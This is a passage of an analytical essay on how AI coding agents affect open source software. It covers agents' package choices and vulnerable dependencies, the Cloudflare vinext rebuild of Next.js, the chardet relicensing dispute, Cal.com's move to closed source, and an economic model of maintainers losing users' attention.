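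Even when users choose their own tools, a model can push them toward popular ones by being better at using those tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles, each in nine languages. The models succeeded significantly more often in mainstream languages than in niche ones such as Erlang and Racket. A developer who keeps getting broken Racket code has a reason to switch to Python. The researchers consider their results consistent with a feedback loop, but they can't separate the effect of AI from the advantages that popular languages already had.

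Both studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, and neither puzzle-solving nor writing a first draft is much like an agent's normal work. Gu and colleagues submitted each solution as the model first wrote it. An agent can read the error message and try again, which should help most in languages where its first attempts often fail to compile.

### What Claude Code picks

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) on four small, new, working repositories. They wrote 100 prompts, with five wordings for each of 20 kinds of tool. A typical one was "i need a database, what should i use", and no prompt named a tool. In each repository, each model answered every suitable prompt three times. This gave 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had a clear main choice.

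| Kind of tool | Most common choice | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Automated builds and tests | GitHub Actions, 93.8% | Vercel CI, 6.2% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91.4% | Own code, 8.6% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90.1% | Radix UI, 4.2% |
| Managing an app's data on screen | Zustand, 64.8% | TanStack Query, 19.3% |
| Sending email | Resend, 62.7% | Own code, 21.6% |
| Package installer | pnpm, 56.3% | npm, 23.0% |
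| Login systems | Own code, 47.7% | NextAuth.js, 31.2% |
| Switches that turn features on or off | Own code, 68.8% | LaunchDarkly, 21.3% |

These choices are very concentrated, but they don't always favour the established tool. Claude Code mentioned Redux, a well-known alternative to Zustand, 23 times but never made it the main choice. It also chose pnpm more than twice as often as npm. Agents may therefore change which package leads a market as well as strengthen the current leader.

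The study doesn't compare Claude Code with people choosing tools for the same projects, so it can't show whether the agent's choices are more concentrated than theirs. It also can't show whether the agent picks a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data. Several of the leading choices, including Stripe, are commercial services rather than open source packages. Claude Code also extracted the choices from its own responses. The 2,073 choices come from repeated runs of 100 prompts, so they provide less independent evidence than choices from 2,073 different prompts would.

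Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying (2026), is paid to help makers of developer tools get agents to find and use their products, so it benefits if those makers believe that agents decide which tools succeed. But it published its method and a long list of limitations.

Different agents may favour different packages, which would reduce concentration across the market. Ong and Vikati found that the three Claude models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories when comparing projects in the same programming language, but all three models come from one company. In later studies, Amplifying found that the Chinese models Kimi and GLM made different choices from Claude, and that asking in Chinese rather than English also changed the results. It also found that OpenAI's Dots agent builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default. An agent's developer can influence such choices directly, regardless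 of what is popular in the training data.

### What happens in real projects

People often specify what matters to them and leave the rest to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. These programs often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random results repeatable. Among programs that set one, the share using the number 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026. Variable names and routine data handling also became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning methods didn't.

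Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the method themselves and leaving the seed to the AI. A shop owner who asks an agent to "convert these dates" also leaves the choice of package to the agent, so package choices could converge in the same way. Kaggle contestants have an unusually strong reason to try something different, since copying everyone else's method won't win. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent rise in code similarity in 50 long-lived projects. But it compared functions within each project, so its result doesn't show whether different projects now rely on the same packages.

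*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests to real repositories, drawn from the AIDev dataset. Agents added code that imports a library in 29.5% of them, and used 3,988 different external packages in total. This range is much wider than in the earlier tests, but the pull requests came from 1,832 repositories, most of which already had their own sets of packages. An agent may have imported React, for example, only because the project was already built with it.

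New dependencies are a better measure of agents' preferences. Twist and Zhang found them in only 1.3% of the pull requests. The 2,128 additions included 1,119 different packages, but much of that variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire projects.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found many more additions in the same dataset. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, they counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents and classed 45% of them, about 24,000, as additions. That is eleven times Twist and Zhang's total. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which seems very low given how many small packages developers use in those languages. Their program may have missed some. We can't say whether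 agents rarely add dependencies until someone reconciles the two counts.

Some evidence also suggests that AI broadens the range of libraries each programmer uses. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in 80 million contributions to Python projects up to the end of 2024. It compared the same developers at different levels of AI use. When AI wrote 30% of a developer's functions, the developer used 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. The design can't rule out that people turn to AI when they start an unfamiliar kind of project, which would need new libraries anyway.

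This result is compatible with growing concentration. If a thousand developers each try one new library and they all choose NumPy, each developer uses a wider range of libraries, but NumPy's share also grows. None of these studies tracked packages' market shares over time. A direct test would compare the index for new dependencies in similar projects written with and without agents.

### Which version the agent installs

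An agent also has to choose a package version, and the model may pick an old one from its training data. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes working code for an encryption task and specifies version 41.0.3 of the package it uses. A developer who accepts the code also accepts that version, often without noticing the choice.

Singla and colleagues checked package versions against vulnerabilities already public when each pull request was opened. Agents picked a known-vulnerable version in 2.46% of their additions and updates, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version already existed in 87% of the agents' cases. Moving to it would have required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases but only 13% of people's.

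Agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, a net increase of 98, while people's changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316. But the two groups were doing different work. People changed an average of 9.6 dependencies per pull request and agents 1.6, so the human sample probably includes more large clean-ups to update old packages. The data end in the summer of 2025. An agent can avoid most of these mistakes by checking the registry and a list of known vulnerabilities before it installs a package.

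### Writing a function instead of installing it

Agents can also reduce dependence on packages by writing the code themselves. Nolan Lawson's most popular npm package, blob-util, helps JavaScript programmers handle blocks of raw data and gets more than five million downloads a week. In *The fate of “small” open source* (Lawson, 2025), he writes that most developers would now happily have a model generate such code, and concludes that the era of "small, low-value libraries" is over (quoted in Willison, 2025). Browsers and JavaScript itself had already added some of these libraries' functions.

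The download figure shows this can take a long time to affect an established package. Programs that already use blob-util keep installing it, so the change should appear first in new projects. Ong and Vikati found some sign of it there, since Claude Code wrote its own solution in 12% of its main choices. Their manual check of 50 such cases suggested about a fifth were ambiguous, so the true share is probably nearer 10%. Custom code doesn't always remove dependencies. In the Python project, Claude Code always built its own login system, but it used existing packages for passwords and login tokens.

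Jeff Huntley, quoted in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate them?*, argues more broadly that if a package is common enough for people to trust it, the training data will contain enough similar code for a model to write a replacement. He makes exceptions for projects such as React and PyTorch, which are valuable partly because so many people use them. The argument works best for small functions that never need to change. A time zone package needs an update whenever a government changes its clock rules, and a replacement that an agent wrote last year won't receive that update.

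In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) tested how far third-party packages can be replaced. With AI help, they wrote 44 Python modules that use only the standard library, most of them to replace popular packages. They ran each replacement and its original on the same inputs and treated any difference in output as a failure. About two thirds of the modules ran at least half as fast as the originals, and some were 5 to 115 times faster because they left out features that slowed the originals down. The replacements removed 88 indirect dependencies maintained by 128 PyPI accounts.

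Replacing a package worked poorly where the original relied on fast compiled code. Ding and Stevens's module for PNG images was 7 to 45 times slower than the usual package, and they didn't attempt large numerical libraries such as NumPy. Simple modules needed only one or two rounds of work with the model, but for the largest ones a developer had to design the structure first. Ding and Stevens also needed the original packages to test their modules against, and a developer who asks an agent for a quick date function probably won't run such a comparison.

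If agents mostly replace small packages, programs will have fewer dependencies, but large projects will make up more of those that remain. The concentration index could therefore rise while total dependence on packages falls.

Agents could also spread use across more packages by making obscure ones easier to adopt. Twist and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reliably used unfamiliar tools when they could look up the documentation. The maintainer of a little-known date package can therefore make it easier for agents to use by publishing clear instructions and examples, but an agent still has to consider the package first. Fewer people may also have checked less popular packages for flaws.

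### Security, repeated bugs and updates

A program with fewer dependencies is less exposed to attacks like the Shai-Hulud worm. Another attack, in March 2026, used two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. They were on PyPI for 46 minutes and were downloaded 46,996 times, according to an analysis that Willison (2026) describes. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the malicious versions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded by suggesting that developers have models copy simple functions into their own code (*Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*).

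Copying code instead of importing a package protects against a stolen publishing account but makes ordinary bugs harder to fix. If 10,000 programs share a date-conversion package with a security flaw, all of them are exposed, but the maintainer can write one fix and automated tools can alert the users. If each program has its own generated version and 3% of these have a flaw, only 300 programs are exposed, but each owner has to find and fix the problem alone. Dependence can also shift from one package to one model. If a popular model makes the same mistake in half of the versions, 5,000 programs have the flaw, and no registry has a list of them.

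Agents can also duplicate code inside a single project. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 programming jobs, each with five steps that built on one another. They ran four models in two agent programs, for 3,000 steps in total. By the fifth step, 50.8% of the jobs contained a rewritten version of an existing function, up from 13.8% after the first. The share of tests passed barely changed, so a maintainer who looked only at test results wouldn't notice the duplication.

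Showing agents the existing code didn't solve this. They read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written in earlier steps, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Ma and colleagues didn't compare agents with human programmers, who also duplicate code. Still, whoever fixes duplicated code later has to make the same fix twice, and may not know the second copy exists.

### Bought stars and inflated downloads

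If popularity attracts more users, an attacker could fake it to spread a malicious package. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether popularity has this effect with two field experiments in 2023. They first randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages to receive GitHub stars from people they knew, and also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. By the end of the treatment, the median package without bought stars had gained 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the median package with bought stars had gained 69 more. Downloads didn't differ detectably between treated and untreated packages at any check over the following months.

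In the second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, and compared them with 19,102 other packages. The extra downloads didn't lead to further downloads or more activity on the packages' GitHub pages. Shen and Sood suggest that developers look at documentation and recent activity because a bad dependency causes them trouble, and that many developers know GitHub stars can be bought.

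The experiments can rule out only large average effects. The second could reliably detect an increase in mean downloads only if it was about 83% or more. A real campaign could also buy far more stars over a longer period, and an attacker may need only one important company to install the package.

Agents might respond differently from these developers. An agent that picks a package from memory won't be influenced by recently bought stars. But one that searches the web may see the star count and install the package without the checks that a careful person would make. For this reason, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) warn in the published version of the study that fake popularity may be a bigger threat in agentic coding. Shen and Sood propose showing agents a choice of packages while randomly varying the star and download counts. Unlike their own experiments, this wouldn't require putting false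 numbers on a public site.

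## Copying and rebuilding projects with agents

An agent that can write its own date function can also copy or rebuild an entire project. Suppose a company wants the date package to support lunar calendars and doesn't want to wait for the maintainer. The company can publish a fork with the new feature, or keep the fork private and never send the change back. It can also have an agent use the documentation and tests, instead of the code, to build a new package that behaves like the old one.

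| | What the company takes | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public fork | All the code | BSD or MIT: keep the copyright notice. GPL: also release the changed source on the same terms |
| Private fork | All the code, and later fixes from the original | Usually nothing, as long as nobody outside the company gets a copy |
| Rebuild | The interface, the documented behaviour and often the tests | Nothing, if the new code copies no protected part of the old. Copied tests keep their licence |

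Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, keep modified versions open, but a company can still change GPL code and run it on its own servers without sharing anything. The Affero GPL (AGPL) requires companies to share their changes with people who use the software over a network.

### The cost of keeping a change private

Copying open source code has always been free. The expensive part was understanding the code, changing it, and then merging every new release of the original into the changed copy. Suppose merging takes m hours per release, and getting the change accepted into the original project takes u hours once. Over n releases, contributing the change saves time if

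u < m × n.

A 2025 survey of over 500 IT leaders, used in Boysel and Lawson's *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, provides a rough value for m. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, the average organisation kept 86 private forks, and each took about 60 hours of work per release cycle. The foundation values the total of 5,160 hours at $258,000. It promotes contributing to open source, so it has an interest in a high figure.

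If m is 60 hours and u is 100 hours, an invented figure, contributing saves time from the second release. If an agent does nine tenths of the merging, m falls to 6 hours, and contributing saves time only from the seventeenth release. Agents can also help prepare the contribution, but much of u is spent persuading maintainers and answering their reviews, and limits on outside pull requests have made that harder. Even if u fell to 50 hours, contributing would save time only from the ninth release. De Icaza's fixes to Godot, which now tend to stay in his team's own copy, fit this pattern.

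The developer who writes jmmv.dev argues that projects used to be protected from careless or selfish copies because modifying code took effort. The developer long preferred BSD-style licences but is now considering the AGPL. However, the AGPL wouldn't stop a competitor that publishes its source and uses agents to add features faster than the original project's maintainers can review them.

Easy private forking also has benefits. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, cites Willison's argument that AI finally makes the freedom to change software practical for ordinary users. Someone who would once have lived with a bug can now have an agent fix it in a private copy. This requires no work from the maintainer and may save them a review. Private forks harm a project only when they replace changes that people would otherwise have sent back, or when the people who keep them stop helping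 in other ways.

Agents have done less to make copies easier to trust. Automated security alerts match packages by name and version, so they can miss a renamed fork and would not normally flag a rebuild. Meeker adds in *The Chardet Controversy* that people may not trust a fork enough to use it, and that maintaining one almost always costs more than complying with the licence. Agents could lower those maintenance costs, at least for small changes.

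### Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React. Vercel develops it under the MIT licence and makes its money from hosting. Cloudflare, which also hosts websites, had to convert the output of Next.js to run it on its own servers, and new versions of Next.js kept disrupting the conversion.

Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, began a replacement for Next.js called vinext on 13 February 2026 and announced it on 24 February. Faulkner writes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took less than a week, more than 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in model fees. He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, which then wrote code and tests for each feature. If the tests passed, Faulkner merged the work. If they failed, he gave Claude the errors and let it try again. He had to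 correct Claude regularly, because it sometimes built things that looked right but didn't match how Next.js behaves.

At launch, vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface. It had more than 1,700 ordinary tests and 380 that ran in a browser, including some that Cloudflare had adapted from the Next.js project's tests. Faulkner thinks the rebuild needed thorough documentation, a large set of tests, a recent model and an existing open source build tool, Vite, which handled much of the hard work. The $1,100 therefore paid for only part of the job, which Next.js and Vite developers had already specified and partly done. The figure also excludes Faulkner's time.

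As Bleasel points out, the licence allowed Cloudflare to fork Next.js at any time. But a fork would have included the build system that Cloudflare was trying to get away from.

The tests missed security flaws in the new code. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal scanned the code with their company's AI tool and confirmed 24 flaws by hand. The worst could show one user's data to another when several requests arrived at once. The tests sent only one request at a time, so they missed this. The rebuild also left out a Next.js safeguard for users' private data, because the Next.js developers had never documented it or written a test for it.

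Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven flaws in vinext, two of them critical. Pedhapati and Jaiswal had also found some of these. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell security testing, so all of them had a reason to publicise the flaws. But Cloudflare took the flaws seriously enough to fix them. Cloudflare had called vinext experimental, yet a US government website was already running it.

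*Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement. Version 1.0 followed on 28 September, and Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes it as ready for production. Cloudflare had covered 94% of the interface in a week but needed another seven months to reach this version. It now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its Workers platform.

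Agents help keep vinext up to date by checking the development version of Next.js every day. This makes upkeep cheaper, but it works only as long as someone else keeps developing Next.js. If vinext took enough hosting customers from Vercel, Vercel would have less reason to pay for Next.js development.

### The dispute over chardet's licence

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. It has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released the first version in 2006. It was based on Mozilla code and inherited that code's licence, the Lesser GPL (LGPL), a copyleft licence meant for libraries. That licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015.

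On 2 March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than 12 years, released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He had rewritten it with Claude in five days. chardet's *Changelog* reports that it was 41 times faster than version 6.0.0 and correct on 96.8% of 2,179 test files, up 2.3 percentage points.

Two days later, Pilgrim opened an issue titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that Blanchard knew the old code too well for this to be a clean-room rewrite. In a clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Compaq used this method in 1982 to copy IBM's BIOS, the software that starts a PC. Willison notes that the process once took several teams weeks or months, and that agents can do a version of it in hours.

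Blanchard accepts that this wasn't a true clean room. Claude's training data included chardet, and Claude could describe the old design from memory in detail, though with mistakes. He started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old code, but two days after the new detection code was finished, its subagents read one old file of about 567 lines in full. He also showed Claude a few other files, which he had written mostly or entirely himself.

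His main evidence is the finished code. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, with a maximum of 1.30%. The average is weak evidence by itself, because versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 averaged only 3.3% even though the detection code carried over unchanged. Blanchard had added so much other code that the average fell. But the maximum for that earlier pair was 80%, so the 1.30% maximum between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 suggests that little or no old code survived.

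Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that low similarity may not settle whether one program derives from another. If an AI had translated chardet into the language Lisp, the code would look very different, but most people would still say it derived from the original. Blanchard replies that the design changed as well. The old version ran many detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence, while the new one narrows down the possible encodings in 12 stages.

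Much of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the name chardet, which meant that users got the new code and licence with an ordinary update. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* considers keeping the name the real mistake, because he was calling the code independent while shipping it as the next version of chardet. Blanchard answers that most users would have stayed on the slower version if he had used a new name. He has kept releasing new versions, with some changes credited to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

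### Whether a rebuild is independent, and who owns it

In software copyright cases, US courts generally ask whether the second programmer had access to the original program and whether the two programs are substantially similar. When comparing them, courts leave out ideas, standard techniques and anything the problem dictates. If a model was trained on public code, its training data probably includes most popular open source projects, so access is hard to deny and disputes over its code will depend mainly on similarity.

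On that test, Blanchard seems to have the stronger case. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring the new version to keep the old licence. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, thinks Blanchard is probably right about copyright. Pilgrim's argument depends on exposure to the old code, which matters less if courts judge only the result. According to Bleasel, no court had ruled on the dispute by 31 October 2026. The older cases Blanchard cites didn't involve AI.

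It is also uncertain whether AI-generated code can be licensed. An open source licence is permission from a copyright owner, and people have to follow its conditions because they would otherwise infringe the copyright. If nobody owns the copyright, anyone can ignore the conditions. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The applicant had listed a machine as the only author of an image, so the court did not decide how much a programmer has to contribute for the code to qualify when an agent writes it.

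Blanchard later switched chardet to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions, so that it would hardly matter whether anyone owned the code. A copyleft project can't avoid the question of ownership this way, and if agents write most of its code, it may be unable to make others share their changes.

Rebuilds threaten closed software too. The database company Neon used an agent to rebuild its control panel in about half a day for around $100, to argue that the company's value lay in the service behind the panel. GNU, one of the founding open source projects, began as a reimplementation of the Unix operating system. Agents could make it much cheaper for volunteers to produce open versions of other commercial products.

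### Cal.com's closure and tldraw's joke

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced on 14 April 2026 that it was closing its code after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason, arguing that attackers can now use AI to search public code systematically for flaws, which puts customers' data at risk. The company released a separate version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence, without some business features such as team accounts. It said it hoped to reopen its main code one day.

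Closing the code makes an attacker's job harder, since someone without the source has to test the running service from outside. But it also stops outsiders from finding flaws in the code and reporting them. Pumfleet's example was a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in an open source operating system. It's FOSS points out that the system's developers have since fixed it, so the example also shows how AI can help defenders. The forum software company Discourse considered the same threat and kept its code open.

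The closure may also have hidden less than it seems, because Cal.com had already rewritten how its live service handled logins and data, and the public code was no longer a reliable guide to the service. Cal.com may also have had a business motive. Bleasel argues that rebuilds most threaten companies offering a cheaper, open alternative to an existing product, because a rebuild is the same kind of alternative. Pumfleet doesn't mention competition, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

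Another widely repeated example was mostly a joke. In February, the day after Cloudflare announced vinext, Willison (2026) reported in *tldraw issue* that tldraw was moving its tests to a private repository, apparently to stop agents from using them to rebuild its whiteboard toolkit. He corrected this when a maintainer explained that the proposal was "more of a joke", and tldraw never moved the tests. The maintainer wrote that hiding them would slow down development, and that tldraw's value lay in making good product decisions. Tldraw also refuses outside pull requests, and it isn't open source, because using it in production requires a commercial licence.

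The worry behind the joke is reasonable. In October, Theo Browne's agents translated the TypeScript compiler from Go to Rust, and the new version passes nearly all of the original's conformance tests. The developer at jmmv.dev has considered keeping tests secret but calls this impractical and contrary to the principles of free software. Contributors also need the tests to check their changes before sending them.

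### Evidence on forks and closures

No data yet show that agents have led to more private forks, fewer contributions back or more projects closing. Boysel and Lawson's survey covers a single year, so it is only a baseline. Private forks are also hard to count because a company that changes a package on its own servers leaves no public trace.

Afroz and colleagues, however, found that one-time contributors sent more pull requests in 2025 than expected. Useful changes could still have declined, since a company's tested fix and an agent's careless submission each count as one pull request. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to compare what regular users of a package used to send back with what they send now.

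Closures are easier to see, but too few are known to show a trend, and companies were restricting their licences before coding agents existed. Elastic and Redis did so to stop cloud providers from selling hosted versions of their software, and both later returned to an open source licence. Anyone counting closures would therefore have to record each project's reasons, and it can be hard to tell, as with Cal.com, whether the stated reason is the main one.

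## An economic model of lost user attention

A maintainer can lose the rewards of a project even if nobody forks or rebuilds it. Suppose the maintainer of the date package sells a paid edition and advertises it in the documentation. A developer who installs the package herself reads the documentation, sees the offer and may later report a bug. If an agent installs it for her, she may do none of this, and the maintainer may lose a potential customer even though she still uses the package.

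In January 2026, Koren and colleagues published a model of what happens when open source projects lose the attention of many users. They adapted it from theories of international trade, in which firms with products of different quality compete for customers. They conclude that AI can make every package easier to use and still leave users worse off, because developers build and share fewer packages.

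### How developers decide what to build and share

In the model, a fixed number of users each choose one package, and each developer goes through four steps:

1. She pays a cost Φ to build a project before she knows how good it will be.
2. She learns its quality, q. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, so the chance that q exceeds a number x (1 or more) is x^−γ. With γ = 3, one project in eight is better than 2 and one in a thousand is better than 10.
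3. She decides whether to pay a fixed cost τ to share the project, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep.
4. If she shares it, she receives a reward π for each user, in money, reputation or career prospects.

The number of users a package attracts is proportional to q^σ, where q is the package's quality and σ measures how readily users switch between packages. With σ = 1.5, a package that is twice as good has 2.8 times as many users.

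A developer shares her project only if the rewards cover τ, so the least popular shared package has τ/π users. The average shared package has Λ^σ times as many. Λ is the ratio of the average quality of shared packages to the lowest, and Λ^σ = γ/(γ − σ), which is 2 for these values. If we count all the users together as 1, then

shared packages = π / (τ × Λ^σ).

Suppose there are a million users, each worth $1 to a maintainer, and sharing a package costs $10,000. A package then needs at least 10,000 users to be worth sharing. The average shared package then has 20,000 users, so there is room for 50 packages.

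The number of projects that developers start, m, depends on the cost of building them. Developers keep entering until the expected reward only just covers their costs. In the example, users generate $1 million in rewards and sharing 50 packages costs $500,000, so $500,000 is left to pay for development. If each project costs $1,000 to build, developers start 500 and share the best 50. In general,

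m = (σ/γ) × π / Φ.

More projects don't lead to more shared packages, because they compete for the same users. Instead, developers share only the better ones, which raises quality:

average quality = Λ × (m / shared packages)^(1/γ).

### Existing software makes new software cheaper

Developers build new projects partly out of existing packages. Koren and colleagues measure how useful those packages are, to developers and other users alike, with

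W = average quality × u × (shared packages)^(1/σ).

Here u is a productivity multiplier, which equals 1 without AI. The last term means that users benefit from choice, because they are more likely to find a package that suits them. W is also the model's measure of user welfare. The cost of building a project is then

Φ = κ^(1−β) × W^(−β),

where κ is the cost of labour and β is the importance of existing software in making new software. With β = 1/3, doubling W makes a project about 21% cheaper to build. This creates a feedback loop. More projects raise the quality of shared packages, which makes the next project cheaper. The loop also works in reverse when developers start fewer projects.

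Koren and colleagues find that developers start too few projects even without AI. A developer's reward is usually much less than the benefit to her users, so she doesn't build some packages whose benefit to users would exceed her development costs.

### What changes when users work through AI

Each user also decides whether to use the chosen package directly or through AI. AI use is ζ times as productive as direct use on average, and θ measures how readily users switch between the two. The share who use AI is

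v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ).

If AI use and direct use are equally productive (ζ = 1), half of users choose AI. With θ = 3, 70% choose AI (v = 0.7) when it is only about a third more productive than direct use (ζ = 1.33). The option of using AI raises productivity to u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 in this case.

The most important assumption is that only direct users reward the developer. If π̄ is the reward per user before AI, then

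π = π̄ × (1 − v).

Koren and colleagues took the other values from several kinds of evidence:

| Symbol | What it measures | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Importance of existing software in making new software | 1/3 | Studies of what software and other intangible assets add to firms' output |
| γ | How rare high-quality projects are | 3 | The distribution of stars on GitHub |
| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 | Demand for video games in the US, 1994–2002 |
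| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI use | 3 | Field experiments with AI coding assistants |

At 70% AI use, the model gives very different results depending on who uses AI. If only package developers use it, everyone else still reads the documentation, and the reward per user stays the same.

| Change from before AI | Only developers use AI | Users do too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
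| Shared packages | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| User welfare | +5% | −36% |

In the earlier example, the reward per user falls from $1 to 30 cents. A package now needs 33,333 users instead of 10,000 to be worth sharing, and the number of shared packages falls from 50 to 15. Users get 49% more out of a package of a given quality, but having fewer packages to choose from cuts their welfare by 55%, and lower quality cuts it by another 5%. Welfare ends up at 1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.64 of its earlier level.

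Substituting the equations into one another gives two formulas that show what drives these results. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", and the values in the table,

m ∝ π^1.25 × u^0.375 × τ^−0.125 × κ^−0.75

W ∝ π^0.75 × u^1.125 × τ^−0.375 × κ^−0.25.

In the first formula, the exponent on the reward, π, is more than three times the exponent on productivity, u, so entry responds much more to a change in the reward than to an equal proportional change in productivity. When users adopt AI, the lower reward multiplies the number of projects by 0.3^1.25 = 0.22, while higher productivity multiplies it by only 1.49^0.375 = 1.16. Together, these effects multiply the number of projects by 0.26, a fall of 74%.

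### How far the reward can fall

If developers are to start as many projects as before, π^1.25 × u^0.375 has to stay at 1. The reward per user then can't fall below u^−0.3, or 0.89 of its earlier level. This is the 11% limit that Koren and colleagues emphasise. Their general formula is

π / π̄ ≥ (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ),

and ω is 0.1 for these values. To stay within the limit, an AI user would have to bring the maintainer at least 84% of what a direct user does. If AI users brought in nothing, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as grants.

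But this limit protects the number of projects started, which isn't the same as users' welfare. If the reward fell by exactly 11%, there would be 11% fewer packages, but each would be so much easier to use that users would be about 44% better off than before AI. By the formula for W, the reward could fall by about 45% before users were worse off. An AI user would then have to bring in only about 35% of what a direct user does, a much lower target than the one needed to protect the number of new projects.

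Changing the values has little effect on the fall in entry unless the share of AI use changes:

| Case | Projects started | Shared packages | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case (v = 0.7, θ = 3, β = 1/3) | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| 50% AI use | −54% | −50% | −23% |
| 90% AI use | −93% | −90% | −58% |
| Users switch more readily to AI (θ = 4) | −75% | −70% | −43% |
| Existing software matters more (β = 2/3) | −79% | −70% | −40% |

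The model assumes that the reward per user falls by the share of AI use and that nothing else changes π/τ, so the fall in shared packages always equals that share. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that maintainers depend on direct users and are losing them.

### Tailwind's lost visitors and revenue

Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling websites. The company behind it sells ready-made designs, which people often discover while reading the documentation. Tailwind's weekly npm downloads rose steadily while programmers asked fewer questions about it on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In January 2026 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, wrote that it was more popular than ever, but that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%.

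Wathan was commenting on a pull request that would have made the documentation easier for AI models to read. The change would have helped people who use Tailwind through an agent, but also given them less reason to visit the site. Tailwind laid off engineers the same month, according to a Business Insider story linked in the notes to Practical AI's *Agentic Coding and the Economics of Open Source* (2026), an interview with Koren.

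These figures fit the model's mechanism imperfectly. In the model, the reward falls in proportion to the number of direct users, but Tailwind's revenue per visit also fell, by about two thirds if both of Wathan's figures have the same starting point. Perhaps the visitors who stopped coming were the most likely to buy. But agents can also write the kind of page designs that Tailwind sells, so some people who still visited may have decided they no longer needed to buy them. In that case, bringing the lost visitors back wouldn't bring back all the revenue.

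### From public questions to private chats

Stack Overflow shows how quickly public discussion can move to AI. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by about 25% within six months. The estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, which helps rule out a general loss of interest in such sites.

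The decline since then has been far larger. Learner reports in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, an article in the Financial Times's magazine, that programmers asked more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In June 2026 they asked fewer than 1,500, and the response rate had halved from around 80%.

Johannes Wachs told Learner that people still ask for help, but now in private conversations with chatbots, and that OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from these. The maintainer of the date package can no longer learn from those questions which parts of the documentation confuse people, or notice someone who gives good answers and might become a contributor. She may also spend less time answering basic questions, which makes the package less work to maintain. The fall in questions shows that public engagement has collapsed, but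 it doesn't measure how much maintainers have lost on balance.

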